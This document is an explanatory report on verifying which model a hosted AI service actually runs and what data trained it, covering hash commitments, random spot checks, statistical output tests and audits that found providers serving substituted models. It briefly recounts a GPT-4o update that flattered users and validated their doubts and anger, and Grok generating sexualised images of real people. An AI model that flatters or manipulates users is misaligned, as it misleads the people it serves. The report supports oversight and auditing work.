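# Proving which model produced an AI response and which data trained it

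## The claims to be proved and the tools for proving them

Most people use large AI models through a company's servers, and usually the company's word is the only evidence of which model wrote a response. Training is even more opaque, because outsiders have only the developer's account of what data went in, if there is one. Researchers in cryptography, statistics and hardware security have been working on ways to check both kinds of claim. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) classifies this work as "verification", the ability of developers or third parties to verify claims about an AI system's development, behaviour, capabilities and safety. The open problems it lists include verification of training data, proof of learning (evidence that a particular training run produced a particular model) and verifiable audits.

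Suppose a regulator tests a medical-advice model in March and approves it. In June the regulator wants to know whether the same model is now answering patients, and whether the company trained it on a set of hospital records that the law barred it from using. The company readily answers yes to the first question and no to the second. But it will not hand over the weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine how the model turns a prompt into a reply, because anyone who had them could copy the product.

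The company, which makes the claim, is the prover here, and the regulator, which checks it, is the verifier. A customer, an auditor or a foreign government could also be the verifier. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reduces the June question about patients to one requirement: the user wants assurance that Output = Program(Input), where the program is the model that the company says it is running. In the paper's example, someone asks a chatbot why their shadow is the wrong colour, and the reply diagnoses a fatal illness and demands a cryptocurrency deposit for the cure. A certificate that the advertised model produced that reply would rule out tampering, but it would not show that the diagnosis was correct.

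The usual worry is that a provider will cheat to save money. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a framework for auditing commercial language-model services, assumes a provider that cuts computing costs by swapping in a cheaper model or running the right one at lower numerical precision. Serving a different or altered model under the advertised name is called model substitution. The paper's threat model excludes any provider willing to spend more to deceive, which seems reasonable for a billing dispute but fits the regulator's case less well. A company might serve patients a more permissive model than the one it submitted for testing, even if that cost slightly more.

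### From weights to a reply, and from data to weights

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the tokens of a prompt, performs a long series of multiplications and additions with its weights, and produces one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software turns the logits into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

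Two settings, the temperature and the random seed, affect which token the software picks. The software divides every logit by the temperature before converting it to a probability, and a low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely token. Suppose a patient asks what to take for a headache, and the only possible tokens are "paracetamol", "ibuprofen" and "aspirin", with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent at temperature 1, and about 87, 12 and 2 per cent at temperature 0.5. The software then samples a token by drawing a number between 0 and 1 from a generator whose starting point is the random seed. At temperature 1, "paracetamol" covers draws from 0 to about 0.67, so a draw of 0.7 selects "ibuprofen", but at temperature 0.5 the same draw selects "paracetamol" because its range extends to about 0.87.

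So the patient can read the name of a different drug even when the weights, the prompt and the seed all stay fixed. The regulator therefore cannot infer from a changed answer that somebody changed the weights. Even with every setting fixed, arithmetic on graphics processors can vary slightly from run to run. Guo and colleagues separate that continuous arithmetic from the discrete choice of a token, which follows exactly from the logits and the source of randomness. A tiny numerical error that changes one token can change all the text after it.

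The served configuration is everything that shapes a response, including the weights and their precision, the system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model), filters, tools, routing and sampling settings. How much of it may change before the model counts as a different one is a matter of definition. The parties have to agree on that definition before anyone can prove a claim about the model.

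Training produces the weights. The developer starts from random numbers, or from an existing model's weights, and feeds in the data in small groups called batches. For each batch, the training program measures how badly the model predicted the tokens, works out which direction of change in each weight would have reduced the error, and adjusts each weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this many times and saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at intervals. Each update starts from the result of the last one, so the order of the batches affects the outcome, as do the seeds. The effect of a single hospital record is spread across very many weights and mixed with the effects of all the other data, and nobody can read a list of the training data off a finished model. This makes the regulator's question about the hospital records the harder of the two. Training is over, and the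 only evidence is the records the company kept and any traces the data left in the model's behaviour.

### Commitments

The basic tool for holding a company to its claims is the cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one bit of the file changes the string unpredictably, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string.

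A commitment uses this to fix something without showing it. Guo and colleagues give the standard recipe, c = Hash(m || r), where m is the committed item, r is a random value that the prover keeps secret, and || means that the prover joins the two before hashing. The commitment is binding, because the prover cannot later produce a different m that fits c. It is also hiding, because c reveals nothing about m. Hiding requires r, because without it anyone could hash the weights of a freely downloadable model and see whether the company's supposedly proprietary system is that model under another name. If m had only a few possible values, as a patient's diagnosis might, an outsider could hash each one until one matched.

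In the regulator's case, the company would commit to its weights in March. *Sable* (2026), a proof system for language models with public weights, relies on a registry that publishes the commitment together with the model's release. Each Sable proof reveals parts of the computation and reopens the weight commitment, so a provider that used it for a closed model would end up publishing the model. A company that wants to keep its model secret therefore needs the hiding property throughout. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for proving the responses of commercial services, commits to the weights and also to the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), the templates and hidden text wrapped around a user's prompt, the sampling rule with its key, and the rule for when to stop. Each proof fully opens everything except the weights, so a company with a confidential system prompt may object.

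A commitment on its own does not show which model produced a response. The company could commit to the March model and serve another, so each response must also be tied to the committed weights, for example by a zero-knowledge proof (a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else about the secrets behind it). The regulator must also confirm that the committed weights are the ones it tested in March. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which proposes proofs for randomly sampled parts of a model's computation, notes that a commitment binds particular weights, "not a marketing name". If the company that runs the model also keeps the register of which commitment belongs to which model name, someone outside the company has to check the entry. Otherwise the company could register one set of weights, give the regulator's testers another, and then correctly prove that patients'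 responses come from the registered weights, which the regulator never tested.

For a dataset, one hash over the whole file is clumsy, because checking it means seeing the whole file. A Merkle tree gets round this by hashing in layers. Take four records:

```
h1 = Hash(record 1 || r1)     h2 = Hash(record 2 || r2)
h3 = Hash(record 3 || r3)     h4 = Hash(record 4 || r4)

h12 = Hash(h1 || h2)          h34 = Hash(h3 || h4)

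root = Hash(h12 || h34)
```

The company publishes only the root. If the regulator later asks to see record 3, the company hands over that record, its random value r3, and the two hashes h4 and h12. The regulator computes h3 from the record and r3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34, and compares the result with the published root. A match means that record 3 was in that position when the company made the commitment. The contents of the other three records stay hidden. Each doubling of the dataset adds only one hash to the opening, so for a million records the company sends 20 hashes.

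The regulator has learnt only that record 3 is in the committed list. The forbidden hospital records could still be in the positions it never opened, and the company may not have trained on this list at all.

The same method works for any long list of values. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the intermediate numbers that a model computes between prompt and reply. The prover commits to all of them with a Merkle tree and opens only a few, along randomly chosen paths from the output back to the input.

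### Errors, and whom to trust

A check can make two kinds of error. It can accept a false claim (a false acceptance) or reject an honest prover (a false rejection). Cryptographers call protection against false acceptance soundness and protection against false rejection completeness. Both errors are so rare in a well-designed cryptographic proof that they can be ignored, but a statistical test requires someone to choose a threshold that trades one error against the other.

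The test in *IMMACULATE* illustrates the trade-off between avoiding false alarms and detecting a changed model. It compares the logits of the served run with those of a full-precision reference model and flags a response when the two differ too much at too many steps. Guo and colleagues set the threshold so that, by their estimate, the test would flag fewer than one honest response in 100,000. At that setting it caught 42 to 99 per cent of responses from a smaller substitute model, depending on the models and the questions, but only 1.3 to 10.3 per cent of responses from the right model at reduced precision. The experiments covered thousands of requests and produced no false alarms, so the estimated false-alarm rate is an extrapolation from a curve fitted to the tail of the data.

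A verifier who relies on this kind of statistical assurance has to trust that honest behaviour stays within the range found in calibration and that the prover has not adapted to the test. Guo and colleagues say that purely empirical methods generally lack formal guarantees and tend to fail against adaptive attacks. But these methods are cheap and need little or no cooperation from the company, which may be reason enough for an ordinary customer to choose them.

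Hardware-based assurance shifts trust to the chip. A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a processor that protects a program from the machine's operator. In an attestation, the hardware signs a report of which software is running there. Allen and colleagues point out that the verifier must then trust the manufacturer not to have built in a back door. The verifier also relies on whoever runs the data centre to keep attackers away from the machines, because current server designs guard against hostile software but offer no guarantee against someone with physical access.

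Cryptographic assurance replaces trust in these companies with the assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard for anyone to solve in practice and that the software implements the proof correctly. The second assumption can't be taken for granted. The security analysis in *Seal, Then Sample* assumes that the underlying proofs are sound, and the code review behind it did not cover every operator.

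The mathematics behind these tools can also fail. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. They do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards body, and the statement names no algorithms. One of those standards is a signature scheme built only from hash functions, which is some reason to think that hash commitments are safe. Until the companies disclose more, there is no similar reassurance for signatures and proof systems that rest on older mathematics.

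Real systems tend to mix the three. *IMMACULATE* combines a hash commitment with a statistical threshold, and its prototype runs the reference computation inside a trusted execution environment on an ordinary processor. Guo and colleagues nonetheless present it as working without trusted hardware, and it does avoid special graphics processors.

### Checking a few responses at random

Proving or re-running every response is expensive, so many schemes check a random few. If a fraction *f* of all responses is false, a single random check misses with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* independent checks all miss with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of catching at least one false response is therefore

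1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

With *f* at 1 per cent and *n* at 300, that comes to about 95 per cent. The total number of responses does not appear in the formula, so 300 checks give the same probability for a service with a billion replies a day as for one with a hundred thousand. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues used the same reasoning in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* to test whether a storage company still holds a customer's file. If the company has corrupted 1 per cent of a file of 10,000 blocks, 460 random checks have a more than 99 per cent chance of detecting it.

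The method is weak against rare cheating, as Ateniese and colleagues acknowledge. If a company tampers with a fraction *f* of its replies, the verifier needs roughly 3/*f* checks for a 95 per cent chance of catching it, or about three million checks when one reply in a million is altered. For stored files, they add redundant data from which the customer can rebuild small losses, but this doesn't help a patient who has already acted on a false reply.

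The formula also assumes that a check catches every false response it examines. If it catches only a share *d* of them, *f* becomes *f* × *d*. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a provider cheats on 10 per cent of requests and the test catches 1 per cent of the false responses, so a 95 per cent chance of detection takes about 3,000 checks. If one check in 100,000 raises a false alarm, an honest company checked 3,000 times a day would be flagged about once a month, so Guo and colleagues allow up to three flags a day. The cheating provider then has roughly a one in three chance of being caught on any one day, but its chance of escaping for a month is negligible.

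All of this works only if the prover cannot tell which responses the verifier will check. Suppose the regulator resends its March questions in June from an account in its own name. The company can route that account to the March model and everyone else to another, and the regulator will have no chance of detecting this, however large *n* is. The auditor in *IMMACULATE* therefore poses as an ordinary user and reveals itself only after the reply has arrived, when the provider has already committed to the logits behind it.

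The alternative is to make the prover commit to its records before anyone chooses which ones to check. Ateniese and colleagues draw a fresh random key for every challenge so that the server cannot predict which blocks will be checked. *Seal, Then Sample* likewise requires that the prover can neither predict nor influence the draw before it has fixed its record. This removes the need to disguise the checks, but the records must cover all the traffic, because a random draw from an incomplete log cannot test what the company left out. A prover may also see an unfavourable draw and refuse to answer. *Seal, Then Sample* leaves refusals to a policy outside the protocol. The safe policy for the regulator is to count a refusal as a failed check, because a company could otherwise pass every time by refusing the checks it would fail.

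## What it means to be the same model

When the regulator asks in June whether the same model is still answering patients, the company's "yes" could mean any of three things.

"The same model" may mean only a model with the same name. Patients can open the same product, and hospital software can send requests to the same address, after the company has changed the model behind them. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a survey of how nine AI companies disclose changes to models already in service, reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat for nineteen months across ten documented releases. Such a name is an alias, which the company points at whichever version it currently prefers. Some companies also offer dated names, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and present them as fixed versions, or snapshots.

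The company might instead mean that the weights are bit-for-bit identical. This definition is exact, and a commitment to the weights made in March gives the regulator something to check against, but the definition leaves out every part of the system other than the weights.

In the strictest sense, a model is the same only if its whole served configuration is unchanged since March. That includes the chips and the serving software, because honest providers running the same weights can return slightly different answers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a study that identifies models from one-token replies, found that different hosts of one model sometimes gave different answers at temperature 0, though each host's answer was stable. A workable definition has to allow for these differences.

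### Five changes a company might make

Suppose the company keeps the model's name throughout. Each change below alters the served configuration. The remaining questions are whether it also alters the weights and how much of the March safety test still applies.

A 4-bit copy of a 16-bit model has different weights. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 possible values for each weight and four bits allow only 16, usually with a scaling factor shared by a small block of weights. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.1 and one of 0.262 becomes 0.3. The file shrinks to roughly a quarter of its size and most answers stay close to the original's, but nobody can tell from the rounding alone which borderline answers will change. The March test is decent evidence about the copy, but the regulator would have to rerun it on the copy to be sure. If the company uses a fixed rounding rule,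 an auditor with the original weights can at least recompute the copy and compare hashes. Customers often don't know that they are getting a copy. Of seven hosting services that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI published the precision of each model.

A new system prompt can change a model's behaviour a great deal without changing its weights. Virginia's lawsuit against the companies behind the chatbot Grok alleges that the published prompt materials told Grok to "assume good intent" and put few limits on sexual content (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). For the medical model, a March finding about what the weights can do, such as whether the model can work out a lethal dose, still applies in June, but a finding about what it tells patients may not, since the old prompt may be why it told people with chest pain to go to hospital.

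A safety filter is usually a separate program that blocks some prompts or replies. If a company adds one and changes nothing else, the model's weights stay the same. Any earlier finding that the service never gave a dangerous answer still holds, because a filter that only blocks cannot write new advice. But a finding that the service answers certain questions may no longer hold. The filter might, for example, block a question about overdose symptoms from someone who urgently needs the reply. Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own service does not, so a hospital that buys an OpenAI model through Azure gets different behaviour from the same underlying model.

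If a router sends some requests to a smaller model, the March test covers only the requests that still reach the tested model. A regulator who repeated the test could easily miss the change, because the router may sort requests by difficulty, sending all the hard questions from March to the large model and patients' routine questions to the small one. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider whose responses disclosed which model the router had chosen.

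A small fine-tune (extra training on a modest dataset) produces new weights. The hash changes completely even if the weights barely move, so it doesn't measure how much the model's behaviour has shifted, and the developer may not know. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that the company expected to be "fairly subtle". Its usual evaluations generally looked good, but the updated model started flattering users and validating their doubts and anger, so OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the rollout. After a fine-tune, the regulator should treat the March result as no longer valid until someone repeats the test.

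Abraham and Bucknall propose that the steps required after a change to an approved system should depend on the change's effect. A large shift in measured capabilities or refusals, or a new dangerous capability, would require a full re-evaluation. A smaller measured drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and any change to a component such as the prompt or router would require an entry in a disclosure log. Approval would therefore not lapse with every routine update, and the rules would still cover changes to the prompt, filter or router, which a check of the weights alone would miss. Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations, and concede that a provider could tune its system to the reference tests while its behaviour drifted elsewhere.

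### When a safety claim stays attached to a system

Ordinary software has a better way to specify which version a claim is about. Programmers using the version-control system Git can refer to code by a branch name, which is meant to point to new versions as the code changes, by a tag, which by convention stays on one version, or by a hash of the content, which always identifies the same content. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, argue that safety claims about hosted AI models need fixed references but currently rely on names that can point to different versions over time.

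Their definitions start with a set *I* of identifiers, such as model names or hashes, and a set *S* of system configurations. A resolution is a mapping

*r* : *I* → *S* ∪ {⊥}

that takes each identifier to the configuration it refers to, or to ⊥ if it leads nowhere. A hosted service may give different configurations on different occasions, so they write *r*(*i*; *c*) for what identifier *i* reaches on occasion *c*. A context *C* is a collection of occasions, marked out by a period, a jurisdiction, a group of users or some combination of these. Referential stability is then

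stable(*r*, *i*, *C*) if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same configuration for every *c* in *C*.

A claim about the system called *i*, meant for context *C*, is bound if stable(*r*, *i*, *C*) holds and *r*(*i*) is not ⊥, and unbound otherwise.

In the regulator's case, *i* is the product name, and *C* might be all patient requests from March until the approval expires. If the company tries a new version on 2 per cent of patients for a week, the name refers to two configurations within *C*, and the safety claim becomes unbound. The regulator could make the claim bound by shrinking *C* to the day of the safety test, but the claim would then be no use to a patient in June.

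An unbound claim can still be true. Ristea and Mavroudis split a claim that a system has some property into two assertions. The first is that somebody tested a configuration and found the property, and the second is that later users are reaching that configuration. More careful testing supports only the first. They argue that without evidence for the second, a researcher who fails to replicate a finding can't tell whether the finding was wrong, the method differed or the model changed. An auditor has to repeat the audit on a fixed schedule or treat every interaction as possibly uncertified. A customer who gets a model from another host can't assume that the original's test results apply.

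The word "materially" is the weak point in the definitions. Ristea and Mavroudis count a reference as unstable when it reaches more than one materially different configuration, but they do not say how to measure a material difference. The regulator and the company would still have to agree on whether a new filter or a 4-bit copy is materially different before either could say whether the approval was bound.

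Most earlier work on model identity looks for deliberate substitution, and there is evidence that it happens. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested 24 endpoints of "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models. It found frequent mismatches for models sold as GPT or DeepSeek, with some premium models responding more like cheap open ones. Ristea and Mavroudis instead take the routine update as their baseline. The provider improves the weights, adjusts a filter or moves traffic between servers, and keeps the model's name without deceiving anyone. After such a change, it is no longer clear which model the old test applies to.

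They also describe a case in between, the concealed update, in which a provider changes the configuration and tunes the new one to answer a verifier's expected questions as the old one did, while still classing it as the same system. Whether the March test applies does not depend on intent. Intent matters a good deal for detection, though, because repeated questioning tends to expose a routine update that alters behaviour, but a provider that has learned the questions can defeat this method.

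### OpenAI's system_fingerprint field

One of OpenAI's interfaces returns a short string called system_fingerprint with each response. According to OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), the string identifies the combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings in use, and outputs may differ when it changes. OpenAI suggested in the guide that infrastructure changes might alter the string a few times a year.

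Ristea and Mavroudis recorded the field 69,600 times between 11 March and 10 May 2026. From a single account, they sent one fixed prompt 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names, in batches of 100, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed. Only the time varied on their side, so any variation in the field came from OpenAI's side.

| Model name | Share of the commonest value | Distinct values |
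|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

The probability that two randomly chosen responses have the same value in this field is at most the share of the most common value. For gpt-4.1, that limit is 7.2 per cent, even when both responses come from the same two-month period. A regulator who compared a value from March with one from June would almost always find a mismatch, whether or not anything important had changed, so the field is useless as a reference.

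A mismatch does not show that the weights changed, because the string also covers the infrastructure and settings. A company running one unchanged set of weights on 37 differently configured groups of servers could produce 37 values. The overlaps between names are consistent with this but do not prove it. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 values with the August 2024 snapshot, or 94 per cent of the snapshot's values, as expected if the alias pointed to that snapshot. The May and November 2024 snapshots shared no values with any other name. The field therefore seems to carry some information about which version answered, but it is spread across dozens of strings whose precise meaning OpenAI has not published.

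Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that even model names that include a date do not lead to a consistent serving configuration. That is right if every difference between servers counts. But they report only the strings, not whether the replies differed, so their data cannot show that the differences were material by their own definition.

A matching fingerprint is also weak evidence that two responses came from the same model. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that responses can vary even when the seed and the fingerprint are the same. OpenAI sets the fingerprint itself, so a dishonest provider in its position could keep sending an old value after changing the model. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer interface.

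None of the nine companies in the survey by Abraham and Bucknall gave outsiders a way to confirm that a response came from the model version described in its safety report. Anthropic came closest by naming a fixed version in its report, but some of the report's figures for dangerous capabilities were the highest across several internal versions. The hosting service Replicate labels each deployment with a hash of its contents, so fixed references are practical for a commercial service. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the deployment the hash identifies.

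### GPT-4o and Grok

The GPT-4o episode is unusually well documented because OpenAI published a chronology a few days later. The company began rolling out new weights on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, the name GPT-4o had referred to at least three configurations: the earlier weights, the new weights, and the new weights with a revised prompt. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance. It said it had made five major updates to the model in ChatGPT since May 2024.

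If someone followed impulsive advice that ChatGPT gave on the Thursday, either version could have produced it, and only OpenAI's own records could show which one did. A researcher who had measured the model's tendency to flatter in early April could not have known that weekend whether the result still applied. This change was obvious enough that users noticed it and OpenAI explained it, but a subtler one might never have been discovered.

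In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X used Grok to turn photographs of real people, some of them apparently children, into sexualised images. Ristea and Mavroudis wrote in May 2026 that it was still unclear which version of Grok had produced the images and which version the company had deployed to fix the problem.

*Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), published in June by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, reports that the developer, xAI, replaced its image model, Aurora, with Grok Imagine in July 2025. X's privacy assessment covered only Aurora until March 2026, so when the scandal over the December images broke, the assessment described a model that had been out of service for five months. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, also wrongly named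 Aurora as the source of those images. The commissioner lists the January remedies as blocks on certain requests, limits on access and refined filters. The list doesn't include a new image model, but it relies on what the companies told the commissioner.

Even the name "Grok Imagine" can refer to more than one served configuration. Users could reach it through a chatbot inside X, the @Grok account that replies in public threads, and a separate app and website. xAI saw no need to assess @Grok separately because it considered the account just another way into the same service. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada disagreed, because @Grok posted its images where anyone following the thread could see them.

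The safeguards also differed between these routes, so a test of Grok through one could not establish how it would behave through another. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of @Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10 per cent by mid-January, while the website and app could still produce far more explicit images. X also blocked some requests according to the user's location, DW reported. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports that nine reporters still obtained sexualised images from Grok after X announced its curbs, even when they said the subjects had not consented. Virginia now alleges that X's January statements about its safeguards were misleading, partly because the app and website still allowed such images.

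The images were enough evidence for the Privacy Commissioner of Canada to find that both companies had broken the law, even though the version history was missing. The missing history matters more for judging whether the fix worked, because an outsider needs to compare results from the system before and after the fix, on the same route and for users in the same place. X told the commissioner that its changes had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half but did not say from what total, and xAI gave no figures for the separate app and website.

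## Testing a model's identity from its outputs

An outsider without the version history or the company's help can still question the service and study its answers. Asking the model what it is reveals little. When Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried this on several open models in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, the answers could identify the model's family or developer but gave its size or numerical precision correctly less than 5 per cent of the time. Comparing single replies also fails. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to commercial hosts of two open models and to their own copies of those models, with random sampling switched off, and the outputs never matched exactly.

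Statistical tests instead compare how often each service gives each answer. They all need a reference, which can be a copy of the weights that the customer runs, the developer's own official service, or answers saved from the same service at an earlier date. The regulator of the medical model does not have the weights, but it can keep the answers it collected in March and ask the same questions again in June. A difference would show that the service's behaviour had changed, but a match could not show that the March answers came from the model the company said it had submitted.

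### Counting answers to a trivial question

Suppose a customer asks a reference model and a suspect service 1,000 times each to pick a number from 1 to 10. The reference model answers "7" in 60 per cent of cases, "3" in 30 per cent and "5" in 10 per cent. The suspect service answers "7" in 45 per cent of cases, "3" in 35 per cent and "5" in 20 per cent.

| Answer | Reference model | Suspect service | Expected from each if they are the same |
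|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 600 | 450 | 525 |
| 3 | 300 | 350 | 325 |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 150 |

For each of the six observed counts, the customer squares the gap from the expected count and divides by the expected count. The sum is the chi-squared statistic:

χ² = 2 × (75²/525 + 25²/325 + 50²/150) ≈ 58.6

The comparison has two degrees of freedom, because any two of the three shares determine the third. Identical services would therefore exceed a value of 6 in about one test in 20 and reach 58.6 in about two tests in ten trillion, so the result is decisive evidence that the services differ.

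With 20 queries to each service, the same percentages give counts of 12, 6 and 2 against 9, 7 and 4, and the statistic falls to about 1.2. Identical services would produce a statistic at least that large more than half the time, so the customer cannot conclude from this result that the services differ or that they are the same.

If the provider sends only a tenth of requests to the substitute, the service answers "7" 58.5 per cent of the time, "3" 30.5 per cent and "5" 11 per cent, so each gap from the reference is a tenth of what it was. The statistic depends on the squares of the gaps, which are a hundredth as large, and grows in proportion to the number of queries. The customer therefore needs roughly a hundred times as many queries (the exact factor here is 83, because the expected counts also shift slightly). An 80 per cent chance of detection at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate requires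 about 13,600 queries to each service instead of about 165.

Random spot checks scale much better than tests based on outputs. Each spot check shows whether the response it examines is false, so the number needed grows with 1/*f*, where *f* is the share of false responses. An output test can't show whether a single answer, such as "7", is false, so the number of queries it needs grows with 1/*f*².

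### Comparing longer replies

Counting works when there are three possible answers. A 50-token reply can take so many forms that a service may never give the same one twice, which leaves nothing to count. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, get round this by measuring how similar the replies are. Their string kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two texts, counts the positions at which both have the same token. They then calculate the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

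MMD = (average score between two reference replies) + (average score between two suspect replies) − 2 × (average score between a reference reply and a suspect reply)

If the two services are the same, replies from different services are as similar as replies from one service, and the MMD is close to zero. In the number example, two reference answers match with probability 0.46, two suspect answers with probability 0.365, and one of each with probability 0.395, so the MMD is 0.46 + 0.365 − 0.79 = 0.035. If the provider uses the substitute for only a tenth of requests, the MMD drops to 0.00035, again a hundredth of the full value. To judge whether a value could be due to chance, the customer can shuffle the replies between the two piles many times and recalculate the MMD each time. If the real value is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, that is evidence of a difference.

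Gao and colleagues tried this on models they had altered themselves, using 25 passages from Wikipedia as prompts and an average of ten replies to each. The test had a median power (its chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4 per cent at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. It could detect reduced precision, watermarking, and fine-tuning after a single pass through 1,000 examples, although it was weak at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It always distinguished models from different families, but separated the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 only 75 per cent of the time.

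In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) need only one reply to each prompt from the suspect service. For each of 100 ordinary user prompts, they collect that reply and generate 100 more from their own copy of the reference model. They score every reply by how far down the reference model's ranking of likely next tokens its words fall, then rank the service's reply by score among the other 100. If the two models are the same, the service's reply is equally likely to land at any rank, so about ten of its 100 replies should land in the top tenth. Many more than ten would mean that the service keeps producing words that the reference model ranks as unlikely.

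This scoring requires the model's weights, so the test works only if the developer publishes them or gives an auditor a copy. An auditor who has the weights can also check replies token by token if the provider shares its random seed. Zhu and colleagues found that their test was more sensitive than the MMD test in most settings and was good at detecting hidden prompts that switch off a model's safeguards. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit copies of the Gemma and Mistral models.

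### Fingerprints from one-token answers

Trivial questions can help identify a language model because models are bad at choosing at random. For *One Token Is Enough*, published in July 2026, Tomáš Bruckner gave 165 models ten tasks, such as naming a random number, colour or city, in four languages, usually 30 times each. Collecting the answers cost $34.44. Asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max said 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

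To check an endpoint (one company's service for one model), the customer measures how far its answers are from those of a trusted deployment and accepts the company's claim about which model it serves if the distance is below a threshold. Bruckner reports that, at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, each occurs 7.3 per cent of the time when the test uses all 40 combinations of task and language, and 10.6 per cent of the time when it uses eight combinations, or about 120 queries. Those rates are too high to support an accusation against a company. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints served the wrong model, the full 40-combination test would catch about 46 of them and wrongly flag about 69 of the 950 that served the right one.

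The test's accuracy also depends on who hosts the reference model. When Bruckner compared an endpoint with the same company's deployment, a genuine model scored closer to the reference than an impostor 97 per cent of the time. With a reference from a different host, this fell to 88 per cent.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply the chi-squared test from the number example in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* They ask the suspect service five questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers, 50 times each and compare the counts with 1,000 stored reference answers per question. Each question yields a p-value *p*, the probability that identical services would differ at least as much. They convert each p-value to tan(π(½ − *p*)) and average the five results. A p-value of 0.5 becomes 0 and one of 0.0001 becomes about 3,200, so a strong difference on one question is enough to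 flag the service even if the other four show no difference.

In trials with 16 current models, this test distinguished every pair when the substitute answered all the requests. For the four claimed models that Miao and colleagues examined most closely, it was correct more than 99.5 per cent of the time, and each audit cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents.

| Test | Reference needed | Queries to the suspect service | Known weakness |
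|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Sample replies to the same prompts | About 250 | 16-bit against 32-bit weights |
| Zhu and colleagues | The weights | 100 | 8-bit copies |
| *One Token Is Enough* | Sample answers from a trusted deployment | About 120 for the short version | Cannot test models that always reason before answering |
| Miao and colleagues | 1,000 stored answers to each question | 250 | Changed settings can look like a changed model |

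### Audits of commercial services

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies that offered four of Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could generate the reference replies themselves. They treated both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as legitimate and flagged an endpoint only if its replies differed from both, at a 1 per cent false-alarm level, in at least half of ten repeated tests. Each audit cost less than a dollar. They flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints, and chance alone would probably have produced no flags.

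All of Perplexity's endpoints failed. Measured by MMD, its Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But its replies also seemed less varied than the reference model's, which a lower temperature could cause even with the right weights. Together AI passed every test even though it had disclosed quantisation. It was one of only two companies that disclosed changes likely to affect the replies. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI. The paper declares this and adds that the company did not see the results before publication.

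Zhu and colleagues found a more trivial cause in a smaller audit. The MMD test flagged Hugging Face's version of a Mistral model every time, while their own test rarely did. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one place. Once they put the space back, the MMD test flagged the service only about a fifth of the time.

Auditing a model is harder when its weights are secret. *Real Money, Fake Models* tested eight models at each of three shadow APIs between September and December 2025 using LLMmap, a tool that sends a service chosen questions and finds the closest match in a library of known models. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83 per cent) matched the wrong model, and three more matched the right one unusually loosely. On endpoints the researchers set up themselves, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest cases and missed 5 per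 cent of substitutions. Gao and colleagues' test wrongly flagged about 5 per cent and missed about 19 per cent.

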